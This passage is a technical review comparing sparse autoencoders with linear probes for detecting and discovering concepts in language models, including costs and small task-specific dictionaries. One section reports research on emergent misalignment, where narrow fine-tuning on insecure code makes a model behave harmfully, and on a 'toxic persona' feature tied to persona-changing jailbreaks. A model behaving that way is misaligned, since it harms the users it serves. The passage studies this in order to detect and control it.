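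SAEs also do worse than trained probes on artificial activations, whose true features are known. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), linear probes for the 4,096 most common features had an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. This gap can't come from human categories that don't match anything the model represents, as the earlier gaps could. But the probes were trained on two million labelled activations, far more than most users have. In a different artificial setup, Korznikov and colleagues found that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, despite explaining about 71% of the variance. If public dictionaries are anywhere near as incomplete, they may not contain the concept a user needs.

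Having very few positive examples doesn't rule out a trained probe either. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained several kinds of probe, including SAE probes, on one to ten positive examples. For the five best, using more negatives than positives instead of equal numbers raised the AUC by an average of 0.045 on spam detection (with 1,750 negatives) and 0.055 on a test of dishonest answers (with 340). Doubling the positives with spam written by a language model helped about as much as doubling them with real spam. These gains were smaller or unclear on spam text messages, which the probes hadn't seen in training. Spam is also an easy concept for a modern model.

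A trained probe can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) analyses a case with three concepts in two dimensions. Suppose their directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), each concept has a strength from 0 to 1, and the probe should detect whether concept 1 is above 0.5. If concepts 1 and 3 never occur together in training, the rule "first number above 0.5" makes no errors there. But when both have strength 0.9, the activation is (0.36, 0.72), and the rule misses concept 1. Tilting the boundary to fix this would cause false alarms when concept 2 is strong. An ideal sparse code could separate the three concepts, but the paper argues that SAEs as currently trained also fail on new combinations.

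### Known and unknown concepts

All these tests start with a concept someone has already named. In June 2025, Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in *Position* that this explains the negative results. Their argument has five premises.

1. In the tasks where SAEs did badly, such as detection and steering, the concept is an input that the user specifies.
2. In the tasks where SAEs did well, the concept is the output. Examples are finding what makes people click on a headline and finding what a model represents while it adds two numbers.
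3. For a specified concept, good alternatives exist. A probe can use the whole activation, while an SAE's reconstruction loses some of it. Prompting steers well because developers train models to follow instructions.
4. Those alternatives are less suited to listing concepts that nobody has specified. An SAE provides a list that is short enough to search and precise enough to be informative.
5. Mistakes do less harm in discovery. Once a feature has suggested a concept, the researcher can label the data for that concept directly and stop using the feature.

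They conclude that SAEs are especially useful for discovering unknown concepts, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones. A concept is "unknown" here if the user couldn't have said beforehand that it would answer the question, though the concept itself may be familiar. For example, a researcher may not know that surprise predicts clicks.

SAEs do lose information, but this doesn't prove that SAE probes must do worse. Discarding irrelevant information can help when examples are scarce, which is why Kantamneni and colleagues ran their experiments. The case against SAEs for known concepts therefore depends on test results, and not all of them count against SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that when labelled data was scarce, removing SAE features worked better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. Smith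 and colleagues consider this a niche case with a simple concept. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs have had successes on known concepts and claim only that they have a comparative advantage in discovery.

The premise that other methods are less suited to discovery is the most disputable. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated human from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. They then ran their ordinary logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it scored punctuation highest, which would have led to the same discovery. However, a probe blends everything that separates the classes into one direction, while a dictionary can list several differences separately. Smith and colleagues aren't sure they would have noticed the missing question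 marks with linear probes alone.

Directly checking a suggested concept protects against false discoveries if the researcher uses new data, but it can't recover a concept that has no feature in the dictionary.

### What features have revealed

The best evidence for the argument is a study that compared SAEs with other discovery methods. Peng and colleagues describe how Movva and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on embeddings of texts such as news headlines, selected features that predicted an outcome such as engagement, and turned the features' labels into hypotheses. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or using the embeddings without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful. The two papers share several authors.

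Features can also help find wrong labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that fired on ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a standard grammar dataset, including many labelled grammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. Judged by the majority vote, the feature was about as accurate overall as logistic regression but more accurate on the mislabelled sentences, so it must have been less accurate on the rest. Logistic regression also flagged many of the wrong labels, so an SAE wasn't essential here either.

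OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated requests. The researchers compared feature activations before and after such fine-tuning and steered the original model with individual features. Feature 10 pushed the model most strongly towards misalignment.

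They named it the "toxic persona" feature based on several kinds of evidence. The training documents that activated it most were quotations from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreaks, it responded most to those that try to change the character the model is playing. Text from the steered model also fitted the description.

This case fits the argument well because the researchers knew the behaviour but not what in the model produced it. It also shows that discovery may require a feature that controls the output, and Peng and colleagues class controlling the output as a weakness of SAEs when the user specifies the concept. A direction trained on harmful and harmless answers might steer the model just as strongly, but someone would still have to work out that it represents a type of character.

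Another of their examples is from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who studied how a model writes rhyming couplets. Just after the first line, a feature for "rabbit" was active, and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Interventions confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme. A probe for "rabbit" could also have detected this, but someone would have had to think of training it.

### Small dictionaries trained on the task's own texts

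Some of these successes didn't use a public dictionary. Movva and colleagues trained their own SAEs on the texts they wanted to study. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) did the same in *BEHAVIORBOX*, a method for finding where one language model predicts text better than another. For each of about 80 million words, they combined a 768-number embedding with the probabilities that the two models gave the word. They then trained an SAE with 3,000 features on this data and kept the features on which the models clearly differed. They found, for example, that larger models were better at predicting archaic spellings. They judged the results mainly by reading them and did not compare the method with other discovery methods.

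Zhong, Keith and Field (2026), in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*, used a much smaller dictionary of only 128 features. They estimate the effect of one thing on another when a text influences both. For example, an article's topic may affect both whether people read it on a phone and whether they share it. To measure the phone's effect on sharing, one must compare readers of similar articles. The description of each article must therefore be detailed enough to capture its topic but simple enough to match it with similar articles.

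The method uses an SAE trained on embeddings of the texts under study, with 32 features active per text. It selects features with an L1-penalised classifier that predicts the treatment (in the example, reading on a phone). If a statistical test shows that the remaining features still improve the prediction, the method adds more of them.

The experiment used 18,331 real newsgroup posts and a simulated treatment and outcome that both depended on the topic. The true effect of the treatment was set to 2 so that estimates could be compared with a known answer. The table shows the results with three topic groups, averaged over 100 simulations.

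| Adjustment | Error in the estimated effect | Treated texts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | – |
| Matching on a topic model | 0.104 | 2.1% |
| Matching on all 128 features | 0.021 | 0.3% |
| Matching on selected features | 0.027 | 4.8% |
| Regression-based method on full embeddings | 0.191 | – |

Selection kept the error almost as low and found matches for about 16 times as many texts, but its confidence intervals contained the true effect in 77% of simulations instead of 95%. On 62,007 EU legal texts with several topics each, matching on selected features and matching on a topic model gave similar errors (0.031 and 0.034), but the topic model matched 20.9% of treated texts and the selected features only 0.4%.

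The method selected between 22 and 109 of the 128 features, depending on the simulation. Zhong and colleagues suggest that many features carry the same information and that the method picks different ones each time. When the relevant topic was computers, it also selected a feature for yeast infections in 79 of 100 simulations. That feature probably helped because a post about yeast infections is unlikely to be about computers, so here too a useful feature may have a label that looks irrelevant. With a dictionary of only 32 features, the method selected nearly all of them in the more complex settings, which suggests that the dictionary was too small.

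The study didn't include a public dictionary, so it doesn't show that a small dictionary works better. The clearest advantage of a small dictionary is that there are fewer features to search. With eight positive and eight negative texts, a feature can pass the Bonferroni correction in a dictionary of 128 features, but not in one of 65,536. A person could also read all 128 features in about two hours, at a minute each.

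This kind of dictionary describes whole texts, so it can't locate the word that matters. Its directions also can't steer a chat model, because they belong to an embedding model. Its features can be very specific to the collection. For example, some features in the newsgroup dictionary respond to the marker "==clip==" or to an "Archive-name:" header.

Fine-tuning a public dictionary is a compromise between using it unchanged and training a new one. Smith and colleagues found that fine-tuning Gemma Scope on chats worked about as well on their task as training a dictionary on chats from scratch. Adding prompts from the detection task made no significant difference, so general text of the right type may matter more than text from the exact task.

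### Data, computing and inspection costs

The costs differ most in how much unlabelled text and computing each option needs before the user can begin.

| Option | Data | Computing | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled examples: from a handful of positives with many negatives, up to about 1,000 in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests | One run of the model per text, then a quick fit | Optional, but useful for finding accidental differences between the classes |
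| Public dictionary | Labelled examples to select and test features; about 400 were enough for *Qwen-Scope*'s toxicity filter | The same model runs, plus the SAE | A shortlist, with labels that are often wrong |
| Small dictionary on the task's own texts | 18,331 texts for 128 features; 80 million words for 3,000 features | An embedding of every text or word, then a small training run | Every feature of interest needs a new label |
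| Full-scale dictionary of one's own | 136 billion tokens, plus 7.7 billion of chat, for OpenAI's 512K-feature SAE | Very large | As for a public dictionary, but without existing labels |

Training a full-scale dictionary may not need that much text. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs trained on 5 million to 500 million tokens. In one series, the accuracy of the best single feature rose only from about 0.76 to 0.81, and most of that gain came by 25 million tokens. But these SAEs had more than 1,200 active features per token, making them far less sparse than most public ones.

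The 128-feature dictionary uses embeddings of 1,536 numbers, so its two matrices contain only about 0.4 million weights, compared with 537 million in a Qwen-Scope dictionary for Qwen3-8B. In such a small project, labelling and checking take more effort than training. Tjuatja and Neubig had Claude 3.5 Sonnet label each group of words and then check its own label, but they still had to correct some labels by hand and discard groups with no clear pattern.

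Once a filter is in use, computing one JumpReLU feature takes about as much compute per token as a linear probe, while computing one TopK feature takes as much as running the whole dictionary. The best dictionary can depend on how many features are used. Kantamneni and colleagues got better classifiers from dictionaries with a higher L0, and Tyagi and Heimersheim found that a wider dictionary with a lower L0 did worse with 1,024 selected features.
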